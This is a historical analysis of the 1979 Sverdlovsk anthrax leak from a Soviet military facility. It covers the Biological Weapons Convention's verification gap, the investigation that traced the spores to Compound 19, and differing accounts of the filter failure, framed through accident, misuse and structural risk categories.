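# The 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax release and the Soviet Biopreparat program as accident, misuse and structural risk

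## Anthrax, the weapons ban and three ways to classify a technological risk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), drifted south on the wind and killed at least 66 people. The release was an accident in that no evidence suggests anyone intended it. But Compound 19 was also part of a secret weapons program that the Soviet Union kept up in breach of a treaty it had joined, so one could equally attribute the deaths to deliberate state wrongdoing. A historian might instead attribute them to the Cold War rivalry that sustained the program. All three descriptions are defensible, and they suggest different remedies. Choosing between them, or deciding that no choice is necessary, takes some background on the disease, the treaty and the categories.

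### Anthrax and its forms

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it, *Bacillus anthracis*, forms spores, which the Alabama Department of Public Health's *Anthrax* defines as dormant cells that may come to life in the right conditions. Spores can live in soil for many years, according to *Questions and Answers About Anthrax*, an archived sheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This durability, and the severity of the disease when spores reach the lungs, made anthrax attractive to several governments as a weapon. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) lists the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union as states that produced spores on a large scale.

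The illness depends on where the spores enter the body. About 95% of infections are cutaneous, in which spores enter through a cut or scrape in the skin, typically when someone handles an infected animal or its hide or wool. Up to 20% of these patients die without treatment, but almost none die with suitable antibiotics, according to CDC's *Clinical Overview of Anthrax*. Gastrointestinal anthrax comes from eating raw or undercooked meat from an infected animal. More than half of these patients die without treatment, and about 40% die even with proper treatment.

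Inhalational anthrax, which people catch by breathing in spores, is the deadliest form of the disease. It is almost always fatal if untreated, and even aggressive treatment saves only about 55% of patients. Symptoms usually start within a week but can take two months to appear, because some spores stay dormant in the body.

Inhalational anthrax is rare, and people who catch it have usually been exposed at work, in places such as wool mills, slaughterhouses and tanneries, where animal products can release spores into the air. A cluster of inhalational cases among people with no such work in common is therefore a warning sign. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of past laboratory escapes, notes that natural anthrax is almost always cutaneous and that inhalational cases should raise suspicion of a deliberate event. The same review treats Sverdlovsk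 as an accidental escape, but the reasoning still applies, because when many people inhale spores at about the same time, it implies that some source released a cloud of them, whether deliberately or by accident.

Suspicion was not proof, though. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the outbreak as the largest documented one of human inhalational anthrax, but it also mentions inhalational epidemics in Russian rural communities early in the twentieth century, long before Compound 19 existed. Livestock in the Sverdlovsk region had carried anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, which made a natural explanation easy to believe. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which would have caused gastrointestinal anthrax, so it became important to establish which form of the disease the victims had.

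Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so every patient must have been exposed to the spores directly. This matters for the investigation because a map of where the patients were is also a rough map of where the spores went.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Soviet program broke the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, four years before the outbreak. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The BWC went further and became the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (*Biological Weapons Convention*). It now has 189 member states. The Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were its three depositaries, the governments that hold the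 treaty's official documents.

Article I contains the central promise. Each member undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain microbes, other biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers any weapon, equipment or delivery system that someone has designed for using these agents or toxins in war or with other hostile aims.

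The article bans germs according to their intended use and has no list of forbidden ones, so a vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep the same strain of anthrax that a weapons plant may not. The drafters had a practical reason for this, since medicine and agriculture need dangerous microbes and much of the equipment for growing them. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization in Washington, credits the focus on intent with keeping the treaty adaptable, because techniques that nobody had imagined in 1972 fall under the ban as soon as someone turns them to hostile ends.

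The drawback of a purpose test is that purposes are hard to see. Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, examines this problem in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. The word "research" does not appear in Article I. A British draft of July 1969 would have barred research aimed at producing the forbidden agents, and an earlier British paper had proposed opening suspect research to international investigation. The American and Soviet diplomats who negotiated the final text left out the ban on research. They also dropped the British provisions for on-site verification, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

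The treaty allows defensive work because Article I names protection as a permitted purpose. In practice, defensive work can look much like offensive work, because a laboratory needs some of the agent to test a vaccine, mask or detector against it. The United States had accepted this overlap before the treaty existed. When President Nixon ended the American offensive program in November 1969, the formal decision confined future work to defensive research and development, such as immunization and safety measures, but allowed research into offensive aspects where defense required it. An analysis behind the decision tried to distinguish the two kinds of program by emphasis, with defensive programs concentrating on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, and offensive ones on mass production and standardized weapons.

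In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk objected that only intent, not the substance of the work, separated offensive from defensive research, and that this both invited abuse and concealed it. Tom Dashiell, a US Defense Department official who helped run the American biodefense effort, replied that a better definition would be "extremely difficult - if not impossible - to develop". Leitenberg had reached a similar conclusion in a 1970 study. Observers could perhaps tell the two kinds of research apart, but largely from what they already knew or suspected about the country's program as a whole, which Leitenberg concedes is circular. The firmest evidence is large-scale production, large quantities and finished weapons, which appear late in the process.

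From 1990 onward, officials at Compound 19 told the Russian press that in 1979 they had been developing an improved anthrax vaccine, and that they knew of no escape. If vaccine work had been all they were doing, the site could have held anthrax legally, and a leak would have been a disaster at a lawful laboratory. The outbreak alone could not show why the site held anthrax. Meselson and colleagues traced the spores to the compound, but wrote in 1994 that it remained to be learned what work had gone on there. Determining whether the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty required separate evidence.

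The treaty also gave outsiders no way to collect that evidence. The BWC has no inspectorate and no routine inspections. Members with a complaint can consult one another under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the Article VI option as weak. It was even weaker against the Soviet Union, which had a veto on the Council.

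Governments later spent about a decade trying to add a verification system. The effort collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. It argued that the protocol would not catch every cheater and would expose American biodefense programs and companies to risk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that most other countries disagreed and thought the protocol could raise confidence in compliance while still protecting legitimate secrets.

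Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. In August 2026, with one session left, delegates were still negotiating the wording on what future discussions of verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group on 7 December 2026 that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports.

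### Accident, misuse and structural risk

The three categories come from a later debate about artificial intelligence. By the late 2010s, most analysts of AI risk divided it into accidents, in which a system fails, and misuse, in which somebody abuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division left out a good deal, and proposed adding a structural perspective.

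**Accident risk** is the risk of harm from a technology or system behaving in ways nobody intended. A standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

**Misuse risk** is the risk of harm from people using a technology unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. For example, someone who fakes a video to disrupt an election is misusing a tool that works properly.

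**Structural risk** comes from the incentives and environment in which actors compete, and would largely remain even if one actor behaved differently. According to one prominent account, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War. Mobilization depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not mobilize only part of their forces, which pushed even defensively minded leaders toward war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the railways made a catastrophe more likely even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

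In practice, analysts can distinguish the categories by asking which single change would have prevented the harm. An analyst thinking about accidents looks for an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. One thinking about misuse looks for a culprit and asks what would have changed that person's motives or kept the technology out of their hands. Both assume that the right change in one agent would have made a large difference. An analyst taking the structural view doubts this and expects that another agent under the same pressures would have run much the same risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

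The word "incentives" can be confusing here because it applies to remedies for both misuse and structural risk. Threatening a would-be attacker with prison changes one person's incentives, and counts as a remedy for misuse. A structural remedy changes everyone's incentives, usually through rules or agreements that bind all the competitors.

Technology and structure influence each other. A technology can change the environment in which people compete, as the railways may have done. One warning sign that Zwetsloot and Dafoe list is a technology that makes defensive and offensive actions hard to tell apart, and biological research fits that description closely. This difficulty forced the BWC's drafters to rely on the purpose of the work. On this view, it also creates structural risk, since a state that cannot tell what its rival's laboratories are for may assume the worst.

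Competition, in turn, changes how carefully people handle a technology. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Either a more cautious engineer or weaker competition might have saved the victim, so the counterfactual test can evidently give more than one answer for a single death.

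This scheme was not made for the technology involved at Sverdlovsk, but the railway example suggests that it can fairly be applied there with some changes. The system that failed was a physical plant, including its filters and maintenance routines, and the possible misuser is a government, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly had a malicious individual in mind. The misuse also came years before the release, when Soviet leaders chose to keep an illegal weapons program. None of them wanted spores to fall on a Soviet city.

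The result of the test also depends on which harm it is meant to explain. A more careful shift at Compound 19 might have saved the 66 people, but it would have left the weapons program, and the danger it posed to everyone else, unchanged.

### One program, two organizations

Many accounts of the case confuse two Soviet organizations, the Ministry of Defense and Biopreparat. The ministry ran the military side of the Soviet biological weapons program, including Compound 19, formally the Scientific Research Institute of Microbiology. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military microbiological facilities under the ministry. Biopreparat, which the Soviet government created in 1974, was a separate body that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization while it did secret weapons research and maintained production capacity.

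They were still parts of a single program. Leitenberg describes four main components after 1972: Biopreparat and the facilities of the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health. The program began around 1928, long before Biopreparat, and lasted until at least 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that it had violated the BWC.

The spores came from the Ministry of Defense's side of the program. Most of what outsiders know about the program, however, comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, some of whom defected to the West, as Zilinskas explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions, although they picked up some things from military colleagues. The contemporary documents on the offensive program remain classified, and the officers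 and officials who ran it have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or was offensive. Testimony about Biopreparat can therefore show a good deal about the Soviet state's aims, but less about what happened inside Compound 19 in the spring of 1979.

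## What happened in Sverdlovsk and how investigators established it

Very little reliable testimony has come out of Compound 19, so investigators inferred what had happened from who had died, which form of anthrax had killed them, and where they had been in the first week of April 1979. The evidence took almost fifteen years to assemble. It strongly supports the main conclusion, that people inhaled spores from the compound, but is much weaker on how much escaped.

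### The outbreak

In 1979 Sverdlovsk was a city of 1.2 million people whose economy depended heavily on arms factories. The first patient with a recorded date of onset fell ill on Wednesday, 4 April. Families later described fever, shortness of breath, coughing, headaches and vomiting, which are early symptoms of many illnesses. The disease progressed unusually fast. Meselson and colleagues found that patients died on average three days after their first symptoms, usually after only a day or two in hospital.

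Doctors had no diagnosis for the first week, and ambulances took patients to their neighborhood hospitals. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, in an excerpt on AbeBooks, describes the dead lying among the living, staff who refused to come to work, and others who refused to go home for fear of infecting their families. The staff did not yet know the disease was anthrax, which is not contagious.

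Bacteriologists confirmed anthrax on 11 April. By then a regional commission that included the Soviet Deputy Minister of Health had taken over from district officials. From 12 April most suspected cases went to City Hospital No. 40, which had separate areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies. Doctors treated patients with antibiotics, anti-anthrax serum and artificial respiration. Medical teams visited patients' homes, handed out the antibiotic tetracycline and disinfected kitchens and bedrooms. In Chkalovsky district, the southern part of the city where most patients lived, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and crews asphalted several dirt streets. Officials buried the dead in one section of a city cemetery, in coffins packed with chlorinated lime.

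In mid-April, clinics in the district began offering a vaccine to healthy adults up to age 55. About 80% of the 59,000 eligible people took at least one dose. Posters and newspapers warned residents about uninspected meat and sick animals, in line with the official explanation. New cases became rarer each week, and the last recorded onset was on 15 May.

### Getting into the city

No independent team could investigate in Sverdlovsk for thirteen years after the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, began asking Soviet officials for permission in 1983, according to his *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993). He secured meetings in Moscow in 1986, and two of the Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak presented their account in the United States in 1988. He was invited to the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

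The team that arrived in June 1992 included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, the veterinary scientist Martin Hugh-Jones, the pathologist David Walker and Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated victims in the intensive care unit in 1979. A local university hosted them. Diplomats heard the team's account just after the visit and reported it to Washington in a U.S. Embassy in Moscow cable, *Visit of Matthew Meselson to Study the Causes and Characteristics* (1992). According to the cable, the visit began warmly, but then officials stopped making appointments and cancelled agreed follow-up meetings. They barred the team from a rural district where animals had reportedly died, and the team never managed to see a veterinarian. The general in charge of Compound 19 wrote that Moscow had not given him permission to meet them.

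Residents were far more willing to talk. The team found 25 victims' families on that first visit, and only one person, an elderly woman, refused to open the door. Most of the death certificates families showed them listed sepsis as the cause of death. The interviewers found that people in the neighborhood generally knew of the theory that the spores had come from Compound 19, and that many hated the military.

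The people interviewed already suspected the compound and were recalling, thirteen years later, where a relative had been in a particular week, so their suspicions could have affected what they remembered. The team reduced this risk by checking interviews against written records where it could, and by using evidence that did not depend on residents' memories, such as airport weather data. It returned in August 1993 and published its main results in November 1994.

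### Counting the dead

Local medical officials told Meselson and colleagues that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records of the outbreak, so the team combined several incomplete sources. The most important was an official list of 68 people who had died, with their birth years and home addresses. Officials had compiled it from KGB records, and the Russian government was using it to compensate families. The team interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, along with nine survivors or their relatives. In the cemetery, it found 61 grave markers with names from the list and five more with missing or illegible nameplates. It also had pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, hospital lists covering about 110 patients whom doctors had apparently screened for anthrax, and full clinical histories of five survivors.

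The team started with a list of 68 deaths and corrected it to the published toll of 66. It removed three people because pathologists had re-examined their preserved tissue and found that it did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. It also added an unidentified man whom the autopsy notes described as a victim but who was not on the list. The team documented 11 survivors as well, for 77 patients in all.

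Many other totals circulate. The Soviet physicians who visited the United States in 1988 reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. Their case count exceeds the 77 reported by Meselson and colleagues mainly because it includes 32 survivors, whereas Meselson's team counted only survivors it could document. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes 96 cases and 66 deaths to the Soviet reports, apparently mixing the two sets of figures.

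The figure of about 105 deaths comes from Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States. According to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, Alibek says he was told this number, so it is hearsay from someone who worked in the other branch of the program. *The sepsis model*, a medical article on how inhalational anthrax kills, cites an analysis that suggested about 250 cases and 100 deaths. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* gives a range of 66 to 300 deaths, and Time's *New report on germ research* says that hundreds died.

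"At least 66" is a fair summary of the death toll, because a somewhat higher number is hard to rule out. The team conducted no interviews inside Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived, so it could not check whether the official list was complete there. A toll in the hundreds looks unlikely, however. If the list had left out most of the dead, other records should contain many names missing from it, but they contain few. The hospital lists recorded 48 deaths, and 46 of those people were on the official list, as were 41 of the 42 people in the autopsy notes. These records may not be fully independent of the list, since they all passed through the same few institutions, but they are the best check available.

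### What the autopsies found

Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, took part in the 1979 autopsies and kept preserved organs and tissue samples. In 1992 they re-examined this material with Yampolskaya and Walker.

Inhaled spores travel from the lungs to lymph nodes in the middle of the chest and begin to grow there, while swallowed spores should first cause damage around the gut. In *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993) consistently found bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs, and bleeding in the space between the lungs. Eleven of the bodies also had a patch of severe pneumonia where the infection had apparently entered. Only 9 of the 42 had inflamed lymph nodes in the abdomen.

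The pathologists found bleeding lesions in the stomach or intestines of 39 of the 42 bodies, and Abramova and colleagues concluded that bacteria carried in the blood had caused most or all of these lesions. Anthrax bacteria spread through the blood in the late stages of the disease, and 21 of the victims also had bleeding in the membranes around the brain, which bacteria from either the lungs or the gut would have had to reach through the bloodstream. Food poisoning would have looked reasonable based on the intestinal lesions and the only pictures previously available to the visiting pathologist, which, according to the embassy's cable, had shown intestinal damage and no chest damage.

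Meselson mentions a gap in this argument. The pathologists had no direct comparison because nobody had properly studied what confirmed intestinal anthrax looks like at autopsy. Still, the chest damage appeared in every case and the abdominal nodes were usually spared, which is hard to reconcile with infection through food. The 42 autopsies also cover nearly two-thirds of the known deaths, so the rest are unlikely to include a large group of food-borne deaths.

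### Tracing the spores to Compound 19

Autopsies could show that the victims had inhaled spores, but not where the spores had come from. To find the source, the team needed to know where people had been when the cloud passed over, and it did not yet know when that was.

The team started with home addresses. In June 1992 it showed the embassy a map with the addresses of 12 victims, all in the same part of the city as Compound 19. As it gathered more cases, it found that some patients lived well away from the area, and nine of these did not regularly work there either. Relatives and friends explained that five of the nine were army reservists who had attended classes in the first week of April at Compound 32, an ordinary army base immediately south of Compound 19.

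The team used the reservists' schedule to date the release. Their classes began at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, 2 April, and they went home each evening. One family's diary confirmed the starting date. If these men had inhaled the spores at or near the base, the release must have happened in the daytime, and no earlier than that Monday. It was unlikely to have happened much later, since the first patients fell ill on 4 April.

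The team then made a new map showing where patients had probably been during the day that week. It knew enough to place 66 of them. (The death toll was also 66, but this group includes survivors.) The team placed most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers, the unemployed and people on vacation at home. It placed anyone who lived, worked or attended classes in a military compound at that compound.

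On this map, 57 of the 66 patients fell within a narrow zone about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine worked outside the zone but lived in it. Placing them at home brought the number inside the zone to 60.

That last step is somewhat suspect, because the team changed the locations it had assigned to three patients after seeing where the zone was. But the result does not depend on it, because 57 of the 66 patients (86%) were already placed in the zone. The remaining six neither lived nor worked there. Three of them had jobs that might have taken them into the zone (a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker), and a fourth was working temporarily in the district. The fifth was on vacation, and the team knew too little about the sixth.

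Eighteen of the 77 patients worked at a ceramics factory toward the southern end of the zone, ten of them in one large open building where about 450 people made pipes. Only 1 to 2% of the factory's workers fell ill, so most people in the path of the cloud had no recorded illness.

The team next checked archived readings from the city's airport, which gave the wind direction every three hours. They looked for times when the wind had blown along the line of cases, from slightly west of north. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illness, this happened only on Monday, 2 April, when the wind held that direction from 4 a.m. until 7 p.m. In the rest of April, fewer than 2% of the readings showed a wind from that direction.

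The team learned almost nothing about livestock in 1992 but later obtained veterinary documents, some of them from Pyotr Burgasov, who had been Deputy Minister of Health during the outbreak and had helped write the Soviet account of it. Together with Soviet publications, the documents recorded anthrax among livestock in six villages south of the city, all along an extension of the line of human cases. In Abramovo, the farthest village at 50 km from Compound 19, a commission recorded the loss of seven sheep and a cow. The first two sheep died on 5 April, three days after the north wind. The animals had different owners, and the team confirmed the losses with the owners of six of the sheep. Nobody in the village caught anthrax. Sheep seem to be more susceptible than people, which would explain why they died so far from the compound.

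The case is strong because these records agree. Errors in the interviews could shift the zone of human cases a little, but they would not affect the airport's wind readings or the locations of the six villages where sheep fell sick, which lie along the same line. Cases caused by contaminated meat would not be expected to line up with the wind.

A few details fit less well with a release on 2 April. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered in one of the villages on 28 March, before the proposed release, and another that died in Abramovo on 3 April, only a day after it. The team found no record of an anthrax diagnosis in either animal. Anthrax was also native to the region, so an isolated earlier case would be only weak evidence against the proposed date. The patients' ages are harder to explain. The youngest known patient was 24, although many children lived in the district. Perhaps few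 of them were in the path of the cloud, or perhaps older people are more susceptible. Inhalational outbreaks in Russian villages early in the twentieth century had also spared the young, which makes the second explanation more plausible, but the question remains open.

### Why there were few cases near the source

General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who headed President Yeltsin's committee on chemical and biological disarmament, doubted that the spores had come from Compound 19. One objection was that a leak there should have done the most harm nearby, where the cloud was most concentrated. Yet only five people on the official list lived in Compound 19 and five in Compound 32, although the two sites together housed about 15,000 people. The ceramics factory, nearly 3 km from the source, lost more people than either compound.

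Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it drifts. Near its source it is concentrated but narrow, so it passes over few people. Farther away, each person inhales less, but the cloud covers many more people. The number of cases can therefore fall much more slowly with distance than the concentration does, especially if the cloud later crosses a crowded neighborhood and a busy factory, as this one did.

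The location of the deaths in Compound 32 supports this reply. All five residents who died there lived in four adjacent apartment buildings on the eastern side of the base. This pattern fits a narrow cloud, since a broad one should have produced cases all over the site. The evidence from Compound 19 is less clear because the team could not interview its residents and did not know exactly where they had been that day. The small number of cases there is compatible with a leak from the compound, but investigators would need records from inside it to test this properly.

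Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001), in *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, took the same objection much further. They proposed that saboteurs had repeatedly driven spraying equipment through southern Sverdlovsk, probably at night. Their main new argument was that the outbreak had lasted too long for a single cloud, which they said should have produced all its cases within five or six days. People in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill for at least six weeks, long after the wind had changed.

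But spores do not all begin to grow at once. In experiments on monkeys, some spores survived in the lungs for many weeks, and animals fell ill from 2 to about 90 days after inhaling them. Smaller exposures generally led to longer delays. In Sverdlovsk the most common delay, counting from 2 April, was 9 or 10 days. *Modeling the Incubation Period of Inhalational Anthrax* later estimated the median at about nine days, using a model that fits both the human data from Sverdlovsk and the limited data from primates. The longest delay was 43 days, from 2 April to the last recorded onset on 15 May. Petrov and colleagues also accuse Meselson of borrowing this figure from a study of monkeys that had breathed contaminated air continuously in a wool mill, but it follows directly from those dates.

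As Petrov and colleagues also point out, the wind hardly ever blew from Compound 19 toward the affected district that April. This supports a single release, because the one suitable day fell just before people and animals began to sicken. Saboteurs who came back for weeks would have had to keep choosing places along the line of that day's wind, including villages far outside the city, and the article gives no reason why they would have done so.

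### The strain

Researchers next tested the preserved tissue for the bacterium's DNA. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1998) reported that samples from all 11 victims examined contained the genes *Bacillus anthracis* needs to cause disease. This confirmed the diagnosis by a separate method.

More surprisingly, the samples contained at least four of the five known versions of one stretch of the bacterium's DNA. Any single strain has only one version, so this suggested that the victims had inhaled a mixture of strains. A mixture is more easily explained by a facility that worked with several strains than by one sick animal or herd. But it would not show why the facility had them, because a vaccine laboratory might well keep several strains too.

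Later work made a mixture of strains look less certain. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, noted that one version had dominated the earlier results, appearing in 9 of 13 samples, sometimes alone. They then found a rare mutation in a well-preserved sample and looked for it in the others. Every sample that gave a clear result had the mutation, and none showed the usual form of the gene. This implies one main strain but does not rule out others, since most of the samples that had seemed mixed gave no result in the new test.

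The same study weakened one argument for sabotage. Petrov and colleagues had emphasized an American analysis that matched some of the Sverdlovsk DNA to strains from North America and South Africa. Okinaka and colleagues placed the dominant strain in a large group found mainly in Europe and Asia. The only other strains in their collections with the rare mutation came from Norway, Hungary and Slovakia. The group shares an ancestor with a lineage common in North America, which explains the earlier match.

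In 2016 Sahl and colleagues reconstructed nearly the whole genome of the bacterium from the tissue of two victims. This was difficult because formalin had damaged the DNA and only about 1.2% of what they sequenced came from the bacterium. The closest relatives they found were two strains used in live vaccines, one of them Russian. They found no mutations linked to drug resistance, no genes that Soviet scientists are known to have inserted into anthrax in other research, and no traces of common genetic engineering tools. The strain looked like an ordinary natural strain that people had altered very little.

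This result is consistent with a weapons program, because a state can make a weapon from a natural strain. Alibek says the Soviet military did so with a strain isolated from a rodent in the 1950s. The result also leaves open whether the spores were a mixture of strains. Sahl and colleagues saw no sign of several strains in the two victims whose samples they sequenced, but earlier tests had not found a mixture in those two either, and the other samples held too little DNA to sequence.

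None of these studies had a sample from Compound 19 for comparison, so DNA cannot link the victims to the compound. The evidence for that link is the mapped locations of the victims, the wind direction and the animal deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* overstates the evidence when it says that all of the strains were traced to the weapons facility.

### When the spores escaped, and how many

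Published accounts give several dates for the release. Alibek puts it on Friday, 30 March, according to The National Interest. The five reservists' classes began the following Monday, so a release on that Friday could have infected them only if enough spores stayed in the air or rose again from the ground. Meselson and colleagues thought settled spores had caused few if any of the inhalational cases.

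*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* dates the release to 3 or 4 April and attributes this date to genetic studies. The attribution cannot be right, because DNA of this kind does not show the day on which someone inhaled a spore. Sahl and colleagues could not even find a steady mutation rate for dating anthrax lineages over decades.

The more serious disagreement is about the time of day. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores escaped during the day on 2 April. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet program cites a Russian source who placed the release in the evening or night of 2–3 April. That source might know things that no outsider could reconstruct, and the Meselson team's timing rests partly on relatives' memories.

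The pattern of cases suggests a daytime release. The five reservists had gone home by evening. About a dozen other patients worked in the zone but lived outside it, and although a few may have been on a late shift, it is unlikely that all were. A night release also fits the wind records poorly, since the last reading of wind from the right direction was at 7 p.m., and by 4 a.m. the air at the airport was still. A release late in the working day would fit most of this evidence. The timing hardly affects the case against Compound 19, but it matters more for working out which shift was on duty when, according to later accounts, workers ran the plant without a filter.

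Estimates of the amount released differ widely. Meselson and colleagues put it anywhere from a few milligrams to just under a gram, while American intelligence estimates were much larger. No outside investigator measured the cloud, so every estimate had to be calculated from the number of people who fell ill. That calculation depends heavily on how dangerous a small exposure is. Experiments on monkeys had given very different results, and no one could run such experiments on people.

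Estimates of the release's size depend just as much on assumptions about how resistant people are to anthrax. If everyone is equally resistant, the people who died must have inhaled many spores, and the release must have been large. If resistance varies widely, a small release could have killed the most vulnerable few among thousands and left the others unharmed. It is hard to tell from the Sverdlovsk deaths which is right, because in either case a small percentage of the people in the cloud's path would die.

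The amount released bears on what kind of work Compound 19 was doing. A laboratory making or testing a vaccine could conceivably lose a few milligrams of spores, whereas a loss of kilograms would point to industrial-scale production. The estimates are too far apart to show which kind of work was under way, and Meselson and colleagues did not claim that the size of the release could show this.

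## The release as an accident

The people who ran Compound 19 did not mean to infect the surrounding city. The dead were Soviet citizens, and the military eventually lost its production line there because of the release. The immediate cause was in the exhaust system of one building, where filters should have caught the spores before the air went outside. Soviet insiders agree on this but disagree about what happened to the filters and who should have noticed. The answer affects whether the release looks like a freak combination of faults, one officer's lapse or the product of a badly run plant.

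### What went wrong with the filters

The best-known version, in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), comes from the former Biopreparat official Ken Alibek and describes a mistake at a change of shift. The plant ran around the clock in three shifts, and after each one the workers briefly stopped the machinery for maintenance checks. On the last Friday of March 1979, a technician removed a clogged filter and left his supervisor a note that it needed replacing. Army rules required the supervisor, Lieutenant Colonel Nikolai Chernyshov, to record the missing filter in the logbook, but he was in a hurry to get home and did not. The night manager read the logbook, found nothing unusual and ordered the machinery turned on. Several hours passed before a worker noticed that the filter was missing. The night supervisor then shut everything down at once and had a new one fitted.

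Leitenberg gives a shorter version in *Correcting The Congressional Testimony of Dr. David Morens*. He was responding to Morens, a former adviser at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, who had wrongly told a House subcommittee in January 2024 that the laboratory exploded. The explosion story goes back to one of the first reports in the West, in a Russian émigré magazine. Leitenberg agrees with Alibek that workers removed a clogged filter and did not replace it, but he says the outgoing shift left a note that the next supervisor overlooked. His account therefore attributes the decisive mistake to the supervisor coming on duty rather than the officer going off duty.

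The fullest account is *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, by Paul Keim, David Walker and Raymond Zilinskas (Scientific American, 2017). In their version, the day crew removed two filters to check how well they were working. The crew later claimed to have told the operations center not to run that equipment until someone replaced the filters, but the message never reached the night crew. With two filters missing, another one clogged and burst, and the air pressure in the system jumped. A worker noticed immediately. The 30 or 40 people on the shift rushed to stop the process, but it took three hours to wind down, and spores escaped throughout.

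Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet program is less specific, citing Russian sources who blamed a defect in the air-handling system. *Ужасы нашего городка*, by the investigative group Dossier Center, similarly refers to a filter malfunction. Taken literally, a defect would mean that the equipment failed while the staff did their jobs, whereas a missing filter means that the staff ran equipment they had left incomplete. The 2017 account includes both, since people had removed two filters and this caused another to burst. Zilinskas worked on that account and the 2012 history, so the later one is probably a fuller statement of what he had learned, not a competing explanation.

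### How the authors knew

None of these accounts was written by someone who was in the building. In 1979 Alibek was working at a Biopreparat site in Siberia. In June of that year he first heard of an accident from a visiting colonel, who had been drinking and refused to explain. He later talked to people who had been at the plant and to army officers who had run the cleanup.

Alibek learned only in 1984 that the supervisor was Chernyshov, after the army had transferred Chernyshov to the plant in Kazakhstan that Alibek directed. The plant's head of biosafety told the story in front of both men. Chernyshov's hands shook, and he left without speaking. Leitenberg attributes his version of the story to the supervisor's own "narrative", but Alibek and Handelman record no narrative from Chernyshov, only that he did not deny what his colleague said.

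Several other accounts repeat Alibek's rather than independently confirming it. Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* bases its account of the missing filter on an interview with him, and notes that the Western scientists who visited the city could not determine what had caused the release. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* takes its description of the filter failure from his book.

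The 2017 article draws on a wider range of sources. Its authors and other researchers interviewed scientists, physicians and technicians who had worked in the city or were colleagues of people who had been inside the institute. But this evidence too is mostly second-hand, and the article also draws on defectors' published accounts. The 2012 history has similar limits. Zilinskas explains that he and Leitenberg used interviews with Biopreparat employees, memoirs by weapons scientists and articles by Russian investigative reporters.

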